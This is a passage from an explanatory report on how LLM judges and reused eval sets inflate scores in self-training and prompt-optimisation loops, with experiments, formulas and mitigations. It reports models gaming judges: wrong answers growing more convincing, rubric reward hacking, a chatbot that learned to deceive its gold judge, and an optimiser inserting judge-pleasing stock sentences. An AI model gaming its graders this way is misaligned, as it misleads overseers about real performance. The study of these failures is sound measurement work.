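Zhou avoided that problem in the self-grading experiment described earlier by using questions with known answers. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote and graded four answers to each of 128 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then learned from its own verdicts through DPO. Zhou then checked the judge's verdicts on 1,319 separate test questions against whether each answer exactly matched the correct one. Neither the judge nor the training process used the correct answers.

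Over two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The final figures are averages of three training runs with different random seeds. The final gap between pass rate and accuracy was 73.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs.

The model's wrong answers became more convincing during training, so a more lenient judge cannot fully explain the inflation. On a subset of 128 questions, Zhou had the original judge, frozen before training, grade the wrong answers from both stages. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. The wrong answers it accepted also became shorter on average, so a check for growing length would have missed the problem. Rewarding exact matches with the same algorithm and data caused no inflation, as the first section described, which suggests that the judge's verdicts were the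 cause.

### The ceiling on the gap

Let a be the candidate's accuracy, F the judge's false-positive rate and M its false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge passes a share 1 − M of the correct answers and a share F of the wrong ones, so

pass rate = a(1 − M) + (1 − a)F

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap:

gap = (1 − a)F − aM

Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of correct ones. Accuracy was 20.9%, so the judge's pass rate of 71.6% was 50.7 points too high. This gap is the share of all answers that were wrongly accepted minus the share that were wrongly rejected, or 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036.

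F can't exceed 1 and M can't be negative, so the gap can't exceed 1 − a. This ceiling is simple arithmetic, since no judge can pass more than 100% of answers. The interesting result is how close training came to it:

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling, in points | Gap after training, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 |
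| Qwen3-4B, harder variant of GSM8K, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 |

The third row comes from a single run. The judge in that run still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but the gap was small because the model made few mistakes. The risk of score inflation is therefore greatest on tasks that the system usually fails, which are often the tasks developers most want to improve.

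Zhou suggests estimating the risk in advance by multiplying the judge's initial false-positive rate by 1 − a. This estimate correctly predicted a weaker effect for Llama 3.1-8B, which initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers. But a judge that starts out stricter is not always safer. Among the Qwen models, the 8B judge began with the lowest false-positive rate, at 44%, and ended with the highest, at 93%.

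### Why other judges accepted the same mistakes

Zhou then gave the answers to judges that had played no part in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each one accepted in a single run, the mildest of the three:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
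| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Llama looks the most resistant, but it also became worse at recognising correct answers. Before training, it accepted 75% of correct answers and 48% of wrong ones. Afterwards, it accepted 65% of correct answers and 57% of wrong ones, which made its verdict almost useless for telling them apart.

The last row shows the strictest possible panel, which rejects an answer if any of its three members rejects it. Averaged over all three runs, its false-positive rate rose from 43.6% to 65.1%. In the run shown, all three members accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent.

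Zhou explains this by proposing that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. As plausibility rises, every judge becomes more likely to accept, so their errors coincide. Counting votes differently would not help, provided that an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection, because once every judge is almost certain to accept a mistake, the panel is too. This model simplifies the judges' verdicts to one shared signal, but it fits the results.

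Training against the panel made the problem worse. When the model was rewarded only if all three judges accepted its answer, their joint false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73% over three runs. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. Accuracy did not change. A panel can still dilute one judge's bias, as in the self-preference experiments, but it offers little protection against wrong answers that every member accepts.

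### Selection without training, and runs that did not inflate

Best-of-N selection can greatly inflate a judge's scores without changing the model. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, judge them and keep one that it accepted. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the unit-test pass rate. With 16, the gap grew to 58.8 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

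More attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge had a 20% chance of accepting each wrong program, independently of the others, it would accept at least one of 16 about 97% of the time. A larger judge, Qwen3-8B, reduced the gap to 37.8 points. The wording of the prompt mattered even more for Llama 3.1-8B, which underestimated the pass rate by 10.6 points with a strict prompt and overestimated it by 72.2 with a lenient one.

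Training against a judge does not always cause inflation. In two of the five Gemma runs mentioned earlier, the pass rate fell by 5.5 and 1.2 points. In the three inflated runs, the false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%, and many more answers hit the length limit. A developer who saw only one of the other two runs could wrongly conclude that the set-up was safe. The Gemma answers became longer while the incorrect Qwen answers became shorter, so a change in length is not a reliable sign of inflation.

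### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject when uncertain had little effect, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, and to accept only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the candidate's answer was still visible in the prompt.

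If the judge really does work independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes exactly the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy as a solver

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems, so the limit on false positives was 7%. Under the ordinary instruction the rate was 71.9%, which shows that the candidate's answer was influencing the judge's supposedly independent check. Both rates come from the 128-question subset. On the full test set, a stricter version that hid the candidate's answer completely had a false-positive rate of about 1% and accepted 97% of correct answers.

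Zhou also used this stricter version as the training reward. Over three runs, this prevented inflation (the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers), but accuracy stayed roughly flat.

Commit-first judging also requires a judge that can solve the task. When Zhou applied it to the 16-program experiment, the 8B judge's gap fell from 37.8 to 22.7 points, but the 1.7B judge's rose from 58.8 to 63.7 because most of its own solutions were wrong. Even the 14B judge left a gap of 22.5 points. The mathematics experiment was unusually favourable because the judge could solve 93% of problems that the candidate usually got wrong with its reasoning suppressed. A developer with such a judge might do better to let the candidate reason.

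Finally, the two answers have to be comparable, which is a problem for open-ended work. Two good travel blog posts may have hardly a sentence in common, whereas correct solutions to a sum end in the same number. Zhou leaves open-ended work to future research and suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or an executable test instead of an answer.

### Rubrics and open-ended tasks

Rubrics are a common way to reward open-ended work. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, with a rubric score as the reward. They used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but did not influence training.

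Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The weak judge's score kept rising while the panel's levelled off. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. These figures are conservative because a credit counts as wrong only if the whole panel rejects it, but each setting had only one training run.

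The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error were nearly the same. A judge might accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, infer a claim the answer never made, or give credit for being on the right topic. The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, whereas the weak judge's score gave no indication that training should stop.

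The second problem was the rubric itself, which a more accurate judge did not fix. When the panel of three judges used the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge on medical questions to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could go wrong.

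*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. GPT-OSS-120B provided the gold scores, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce them. Some judges reasoned before giving a score and others scored immediately. Chatbots trained with the judges that scored immediately eventually earned almost the maximum score from them, while the chatbots' gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and adding rubrics did not prevent it.

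Gold scores rose throughout training, so the reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the most successful chatbot had learned to mislead the gold judge instead of doing the task. This small model, Llama 3.1-8B, also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge. Scores from two judges in different set-ups would have confirmed an improvement, although anyone reading the answers could see there was none.

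A judge's agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict what happened when a model was trained against it. An immediate judge with rubrics scored 89.7 for agreement, where 100 is perfect, and a reasoning judge scored 89.3. Training against the immediate judge lowered the model's gold score, while training against the reasoning judge raised it through deception.

A judge's weakness also does no harm until the candidate stumbles on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which weakness a model would exploit first by calculating

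exposure = answers per training step × share showing the flaw × judge's false-positive rate for that flaw

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. A flaw that appears in 2% of them and gets past the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step, which is its exposure. A flaw that appears in 1% and gets past 90% of the time earns about 2.3, so the first should spread sooner even though the judge is better at catching it. In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the flaw with the highest exposure always spread first, while the flaw with the highest false-positive rate did so in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard questions, where an undeserved reward stands out because few other answers earn any reward. The researchers had deliberately trained the flaws into a small model because they were otherwise too rare to spread during the experiment.

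Some evidence suggests that judges can also help on open-ended tasks. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that best-of-N selection and judge-guided revision improved answers to medical and science questions. In 10 of 16 training comparisons, judges that rated each criterion from 0 to 10 produced better models than judges that marked it true or false, although their verdicts were not consistently more accurate. This is probably because ratings produce fewer ties, and ties give training nothing to learn from. However, the final grader was another model using rubrics, so these gains may partly reflect the problems that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

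### Good agreement, poor choices

Even without inflation, a judge that agrees well with a reference can be bad at choosing between answers to the same question. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. The measure that matters for selection is

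recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice)

GPT-5's recovery was only 21%. It chose the best answer 31.6% of the time, when guessing would give about 25%.

Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. If all four answers to one prompt are poor and all four to another are good, a judge can score both groups correctly without being able to identify the best answer in either. Within a prompt, the correlation was just 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores on its 100-point scale, so 67% of the pairs tied. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random, its expected quality is 0.74, and most of the possible improvement is lost.

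Test sets that include obviously bad answers hide this weakness. Adding one such answer per prompt raised the correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, though the judge was no better at separating the original four. Asking for direct comparisons raised recovery from 21% to 61% when there were two answers, but in a stricter test with four, comparing every pair did worse than scoring the answers. Recovery varied widely among five judges tested on a smaller sample, from 19% for Llama 3.3-70B to 69% for GPT-5.2.

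Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, also found that a judge's scores were a poor guide for choosing among a model's revisions. The model converted pictures of tables into web code, producing a first version and seven revisions, and the judge scored each one. Kim then measured how similar each version was to the correct table, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 476 financial tables, choosing the version with the highest judge score lowered average similarity by 0.006 compared with keeping the first version, even when ties went to the earliest. Choosing the version most similar to the correct table would have raised the average by 0.019. On 272 tables from other documents, the judge's choices raised it by 0.007 out of a possible 0.026.

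Requiring a new version to beat the old one by a minimum margin did not reliably help. On the financial tables, a margin of 60 points out of 100 blocked every revision, and smaller margins did not improve on the first version. A 20-point margin did help on the other tables, but Kim chose it after seeing the results. The similarity measure also penalises departures from each dataset's formatting conventions, so some of the measured losses might not matter to a reader.

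### Accepted updates that make a system worse

A gate can fail even when it applies its measure perfectly. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that a chain of updates can raise the measured score and lower the true score at every step. The true score counts the tasks that a program completes correctly given enough time, and the measured score counts only those it completes correctly within a time limit.

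Consider a program that solves six tasks correctly but too slowly. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another:

| Version | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because each one adds a point to the measured score. The losses don't lower that score, because the broken tasks already counted as failures. With any even number of tasks, such a chain of updates can raise the measured score from zero to half the number of tasks, while the true score falls from the full number to half. The proof doesn't rely on noise or on any attempt to fool the gate. The same arithmetic applies to a model judge that rewards one quality and ignores another,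 if each update improves the first and worsens the second.

In the last row the two scores are equal. A developer who audited only the final version would find its score accurate but would not learn that the original was twice as good. To detect the loss, she would have to test both versions with a longer time limit, which Moser and colleagues recommend doing occasionally. Their example shows that such a decline is possible, but not how often it happens in real systems.

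## How can repeated selection use up an eval set?

Repeatedly selecting the highest-scoring versions of a model on the same eval set can raise the score without improving the model, even when the grader makes no mistakes, because selection favours versions that scored well by luck.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) works through an extreme case in which no proposed change makes any difference. The developer scores the starting version and then N proposals on the same items, and accepts a proposal whenever it beats the current version. If the errors in the scores are independent, the first proposal has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting version, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of setting a new high score, and so on. Therefore

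expected number of accepted changes = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

If a loop keeps each change that beats the best score so far, it will accept an average of 2.9 useless changes out of 25 proposals and 4.2 out of 99 through noise alone. If the scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, 99 useless proposals raise the reported score by about 10 points on average, while the expected gain on new items is zero. A developer can estimate this false gain by running the same loop with shuffled feedback or with changes that cannot help.

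### The winner's curse

Real proposals differ in quality, so the winner usually deserves part of its lead. Hu and Tang calculate how much of the lead is luck. In each round, K candidates compete to replace the current version, and for each one

measured gain = true gain + shared error + candidate's own error

The shared error comes from comparing every candidate with the same current version on the same items. It doesn't affect which candidate wins and, on fresh items, it averages zero. The rest of the calculation uses five quantities:

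- n is the number of items in the selection set.
- v is the variance of a candidate's own error on one item, so over n items that error has a variance of v/n.
- s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains.
- σ is the standard deviation of their measured gains within a round, where σ² = s² + v/n.
- κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution: 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16.

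If the gains and errors are normally distributed, the best-scoring candidate leads the round's average by σ × κ. The real share of that lead is h² = s²/σ², the fraction of the variation that reflects true differences. The rest is luck, so

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Suppose a model writes four candidates whose true gains have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and v is 0.05. With 16 items, the candidates' own errors have a standard deviation of √(0.05/16), or 5.6 points. Then σ is √(2² + 5.6²), or 5.9 points, and h² is about 0.11. The expected overstatement is therefore 0.89 × 5.9 × 1.03, or 5.4 points.

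| Items | Winner's measured lead over the average candidate | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.1 points | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| 64 | 3.5 points | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 256 | 2.5 points | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Writing more candidates without adding items increases the overstatement. With 16 candidates and 16 items, the real part of the lead rises from 0.7 to 1.2 points, but the part due to luck rises from 5.4 to 9.3. A leaderboard has the same problem if a company tests many variants privately and publishes only the best.

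These figures are for the best candidate in each round, before the gate accepts or rejects it. Among accepted candidates, the overstatement is larger when most proposals are harmful, because a harmful change passes only if noise raises its score enough. For example, if a single candidate is truly 5.6 points worse than the current version and the noise has a standard deviation of 5.6 points, the gate accepts it about 16% of the time. When it does, the average error is 8.5 points, so the developer sees an average gain of about 3 points from a change that lowers true performance by 5.6.

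### Gains on 600 held-out items

Hu and Tang tested the formula in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each task had 600 held-out items. In some runs they also scored every candidate on these items and found that most changes were harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but in the Qwen2.5 runs only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they would have replaced. With 16 selection items, between 1% and 51% of a winner's measured lead remained on other items, depending on the setting. The formula predicted this share to within about 6 percentage points on average.

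They then wrote down their design and hypotheses before starting a larger study. It used new held-out items, with 20 rounds per run and eight runs per condition. The gap in the table is the final score on the selection set minus held-out accuracy, under the basic gate that accepts any higher score.

| Model and task | Gap, 16 items | Gap, 64 items | Gap, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
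|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | +13.7 | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | +14.0 | +20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | +1.5 | +3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The difference was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). In the 16-item loops on Banking77, the score on the selection items rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6. A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but had no clear benefit on the other tasks.

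The problem is worse when a developer's prompt is already good, because there is less real improvement to find. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from a competent instruction, the average reported gains in loops with 16 items were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

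Widely used tools for improving prompts can have the same problem. GEPA revises an instruction using examples where it failed, then returns the version that scores best on a validation set reused throughout the run. MIPROv2 generates a batch of instructions at the start and searches among them. Hu and Tang ran both tools from simple starting prompts, five times per condition, and limited GEPA to 1,000 scored answers.

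| Tool and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA and MIPROv2 use these scores internally to choose a prompt. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so the table doesn't cast doubt on them.

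GEPA's real gain was about the same with 16 items as with 256. Testing each version on a small set takes fewer scored answers, so the same budget allows more search. After 2,250 scored answers, GEPA had collected 91 versions with 16 items and nine with 256. A developer on a fixed budget may therefore find equally good prompts with a small set, but she can't use the scores on that set to tell how good they are. MIPROv2 considered nearly the same instructions with both set sizes, and on TREC it chose better with the larger set.

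### How reuse affects later rounds

The error in a measured gain is the new candidate's luck on the selection set minus the current version's luck. Suppose the current version would get 60% of all tasks right but scores 68% on the selection set. Its reported score includes those 8 points of luck for as long as it stays the current version.

The same luck makes the current version harder to replace. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 57% now needs more than 11 points of luck to get past the gate, so the loop accepts fewer harmful changes. But a rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% also fails unless it is lucky by more than 3 points. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Lock-in is weaker if a rewrite keeps most of the old wording and so inherits the old luck.

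Their results fit this account. With 16 items, the eval overstated the gains from changes accepted in the first round by 9.1 points on average. For changes accepted after an earlier acceptance, it overstated the gains by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 given by the formula for fresh items. These errors add up, so total inflation still grew, from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20. With 256 items, it grew from zero to 1.7 points.

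It is less clear whether lock-in makes loops miss real improvements. Among the runs with complete held-out scores, 61% of first-round candidates beat the current version on the selection set and 50% beat it on held-out items. In rounds 11 to 20, only 1.7% beat it on the selection set, but 16% still beat it on held-out items. Most of those late held-out gains were under 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero even with 600 items.

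Drawing new items every round prevents luck from earlier rounds from carrying over, but it also removes the protection against harmful changes. Hu and Tang tried this in one small experiment on TREC, with 64 items and three runs per condition. The loops with fresh items accepted 33 changes, of which 39% were harmful, while the loops that reused items accepted 16, of which 25% were harmful. The final gain was 14.4 points with fresh items and 21.3 with reused items. With so few runs, the difference in harmful changes could be due to chance, and the fresh-item loops also had fewer valid candidates to choose from.

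### Stricter gates

An obvious response is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, compares accepting every higher score to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and reports whichever look good. PACE replaces that rule with a betting game. The new and current versions answer the same items, and only items that exactly one of them gets right count. The game starts with a stake of 1 and, after each such item,

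stake = stake × 1.5 if the new version was right, or × 0.5 if the current version was right

PACE accepts the change if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, but seven are not. If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. That limit holds however often the developer checks the result, so she can stop as soon as the stake gets there.

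ZayxShawn tested PACE with small Qwen2.5 models, using 40 items for selection and 120 others to check each accepted change. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large real improvement. The basic gate accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on the 120 check items. PACE accepted only the one real improvement. In a second experiment, the models' answers varied from run to run and no large improvement was available. The basic gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, at least 72% of them false, while PACE accepted fewer than one. The false changes lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points but did little or no clear damage to the larger models.

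The 5% limit applies to each decision, so a loop that tests 100 useless changes could still accept five on average. Hu and Tang add that the limit holds for a candidate chosen in advance and tested on fresh items. Picking the best of several candidates first, or reusing the items, invalidates it.

Hu and Tang's own results for stricter gates were disappointing. In the pre-registered runs with 16 items, they compared the basic gate with three alternatives:

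- A standard significance test, applied to the items on which two versions differ, ended 7.4 and 12.3 points behind the basic gate for the two models on TREC.
- A threshold calculated from how often changes had helped in a pilot run ended 2.1 points behind on average (p = 0.06).
- Choosing a winner on half the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points behind, which could be chance.

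The calibrated threshold had done better when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, it improved the average decision by 0.77 points, mainly by accepting changes much less often. Over a whole run, however, this caution can mean rejecting real improvements. Large gains were available early on TREC, but a strict test on 16 items can rarely confirm even those. In three exploratory TREC runs, a betting test similar to PACE accepted nothing, while the basic gate gained 15.8 points. With 64 items, the betting test gained 16.0 points and the basic gate gained 17.8.

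The two papers' results are compatible. In ZayxShawn's experiments, there was either one very large improvement to find or almost none, and a strict gate misses least in those cases. In Hu and Tang's TREC loops, there were several moderate improvements to find but very few items for detecting them. A strict gate is therefore most useful late in a project, when real improvements are rare and an unnecessary change is harmful, but it doesn't make up for a selection set that is too small.

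### When the same test gives different results

Luck can also come from variation between runs. An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so its score can change even if the tasks stay the same. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied this with two methods that repeatedly rewrite an agent's prompts and skills. They took every version the methods had produced on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and ran it eight more times on the same tasks. The originally reported gains were 6.9 to 9.0 points, but on re-evaluation the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

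These tasks were not new, so the gains that disappeared had come from variation between runs. Running each task several times would have revealed that variation. Repeated runs don't remove the luck in which tasks were chosen, so a developer needs new tasks to address that.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether selection could find good candidates in a fixed pool of 100 skills. After one attempt per task, the execution score identified the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, which is about chance. Model judges that read the full record of the agent's work were right 45% to 49% of the time. Good candidates existed, since the best skill in a related pool beat the average by about 8 points, but selection couldn't find them. This part of the study covers only one benchmark, and the noise may be lower on others.

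The noise also makes it expensive to show that one method is better than another. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level,

runs needed per method ≈ 15.7 × variance of a single run's score / difference²

In nine papers that Zeng and colleagues surveyed, the median claimed lead was 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, where a single run has a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, confirming a lead of that size takes about 23 runs of each method. Detecting a lead half that size would take four times as many.

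Variation between runs can even make an unchanged model seem to learn. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined which individual problems a model gains or loses through self-training, and did not involve selection on a reused set. One common measure counts a problem as newly learned if the model failed every attempt before training and solved it at least once afterwards. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, before any self-training, 128 attempts at each of 60 competition mathematics problems, then repeated the test. The model failed every attempt at 25 problems in the first test, but solved seven of those once each in the second, which was enough for the measure to count them as newly learned.

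Requiring two successes removed all seven, but when Xu and colleagues made 110 such comparisons between tests of the same untrained model, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of unsolved problems as learned. A single control run can therefore make a rule look more reliable than it is. They then pooled 11 tests of the untrained model and compared each problem's later success rate with the pooled rate. This method produced no false discoveries when they held out each of the 11 tests in turn.

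The same precaution makes sense for a loop with a model judge. A developer can have the judge grade the unchanged system several times, with new outputs each time, and see how much the score varies. A gain from the loop that is smaller than this variation is hard to distinguish from noise.

### Estimating the real gain

A developer can leave the loop unchanged and check only the final result on unused items, as in Hu and Tang's audit (see the first section). Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 items takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection items uses to score candidates. The table shows the average error in the estimated gain over 19 rounds, in points. The number after the slash is the root-mean-square error, also in points, which is the typical size of the error in a single run.

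| Estimate of the gain | Loop with 16 selection items | Loop with 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|
| Loop's own score | +10.8 / 15.5 | +1.8 / 4.7 |
| 16 unused items | 0.0 / 10.7 | +0.1 / 12.3 |
| 64 unused items | 0.0 / 5.7 | 0.0 / 6.7 |
| 128 unused items | −0.1 / 4.4 | 0.0 / 5.1 |

The true gain in loops with 16 selection items averaged 6.2 points, only slightly more than the 64-item audit's typical error of 5.7, so an audit of this size often can't show whether a particular loop produced a real gain. Detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred audit items. For loops with 256 selection items, the loop's own score was slightly too high on average, but in a typical run it was closer to the truth than the 64-item audit. A small audit is therefore most useful when the selection set is also small.

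Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more elaborate way to report results, called SIREN. After the search ends, the developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of items that the search didn't use. She splits the pool in half at random, uses one half to give each candidate a weight based on its score, and computes the candidates' weighted average score on the other half. She repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results. Statistical resampling then gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the weights and the scores.

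SIREN was about as accurate as simply reporting the best candidate's score when Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the result it was meant to estimate. The average errors were 0.24 points for SIREN and 0.22 for the best candidate's score. SIREN looks more accurate in the headline comparison because the reference value there is what SIREN's own weighting rule would achieve. On mathematics and law questions, SIREN's results were within about 0.2 points of that value, while the best candidate's score was 1 to 3 points above it. In these experiments, a candidate scoring 10 percentage points higher received only about 11% more weight, so the rule comes close to averaging the whole shortlist. A developer who intends to deploy the best candidate needs an estimate of that candidate's performance instead. SIREN's main contribution is the confidence interval, and its guarantee covers only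 the choice among a fixed shortlist, so it doesn't correct for an open-ended search.

### ImageNet and Kaggle

Experience in machine learning before language models suggests that reusing a test set need not do much damage. Researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same ImageNet test images for years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by the same procedure, for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, probably because the new images were a little harder. The models kept nearly the same order, and those that did best on the old images lost slightly less than the others. If reuse had caused the fall, the models that benefited most from years of tuning should have lost the most.

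*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Competitors could submit many entries and see their scores on one part of the test data, while a hidden part decided the final ranking. The two sets of scores were usually close, and the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

In theory, the inflation could be much worse. Someone who designs each entry using the scores of earlier ones can, in the worst case, inflate the score roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of entries. Ordinary competitors evidently came nowhere near this. Choosing the best of many unrelated entries inflates the score far less, because the expected maximum grows slowly, from 2.5 standard deviations for 100 entries to 3.2 for 1,000.

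Test set size probably explains much of the contrast with automated loops. For a model with a true accuracy of 75%, chance moves the score by about 0.2 points on 50,000 images, the number commonly used for ImageNet results. The luckiest of 1,000 equally good models would score only about 0.6 points too high. On 16 items, chance moves the score by 11 points. Hu and Tang's results support this explanation, since most of the inflation disappeared when the same loop used 256 items.

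Real improvements are also scarcer in a prompt loop. Most of the later rewrites are harmful, whereas image classifiers improved by tens of points over the years, far more than the noise in their scores. People also had reasons other than the score for choosing a model design. An automated loop usually selects on the score alone, and it applies the same rule to every candidate. Agents and model judges add variation between runs, which an image classifier with fixed weights and a fixed answer key largely avoids.

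## What has happened in working systems where a judge approved the changes?

Researchers designed most of the experiments above to study score inflation, but Wahi ran into it while trying to improve working systems. Over several months in 2026, Wahi ran about fifty rounds of prompt optimisation on ten suites of test cases. Seven suites tested whether an agent could spot contract clauses that break compliance policy, two covered other contract work, and one covered code quality. In each round, a model called the optimiser rewrote the prompt.

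### Bad changes that raised the score

In the compliance suites, the agent had to say whether a clause broke policy, quote the words at fault and explain why. A judge then compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. In one loop, the share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding violations. The optimiser had written an instruction to start every explanation with stock sentences full of terms the judge favoured.

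The stock sentences worked because the judge gave too much weight to wording. In another case, it rejected a sound explanation that lacked a standard phrase. The agent and the reviewer had agreed that a revenue target didn't belong in a services agreement, but they gave different reasons. The stock sentences would probably have worked on held-out cases too, if the same judge had graded them.

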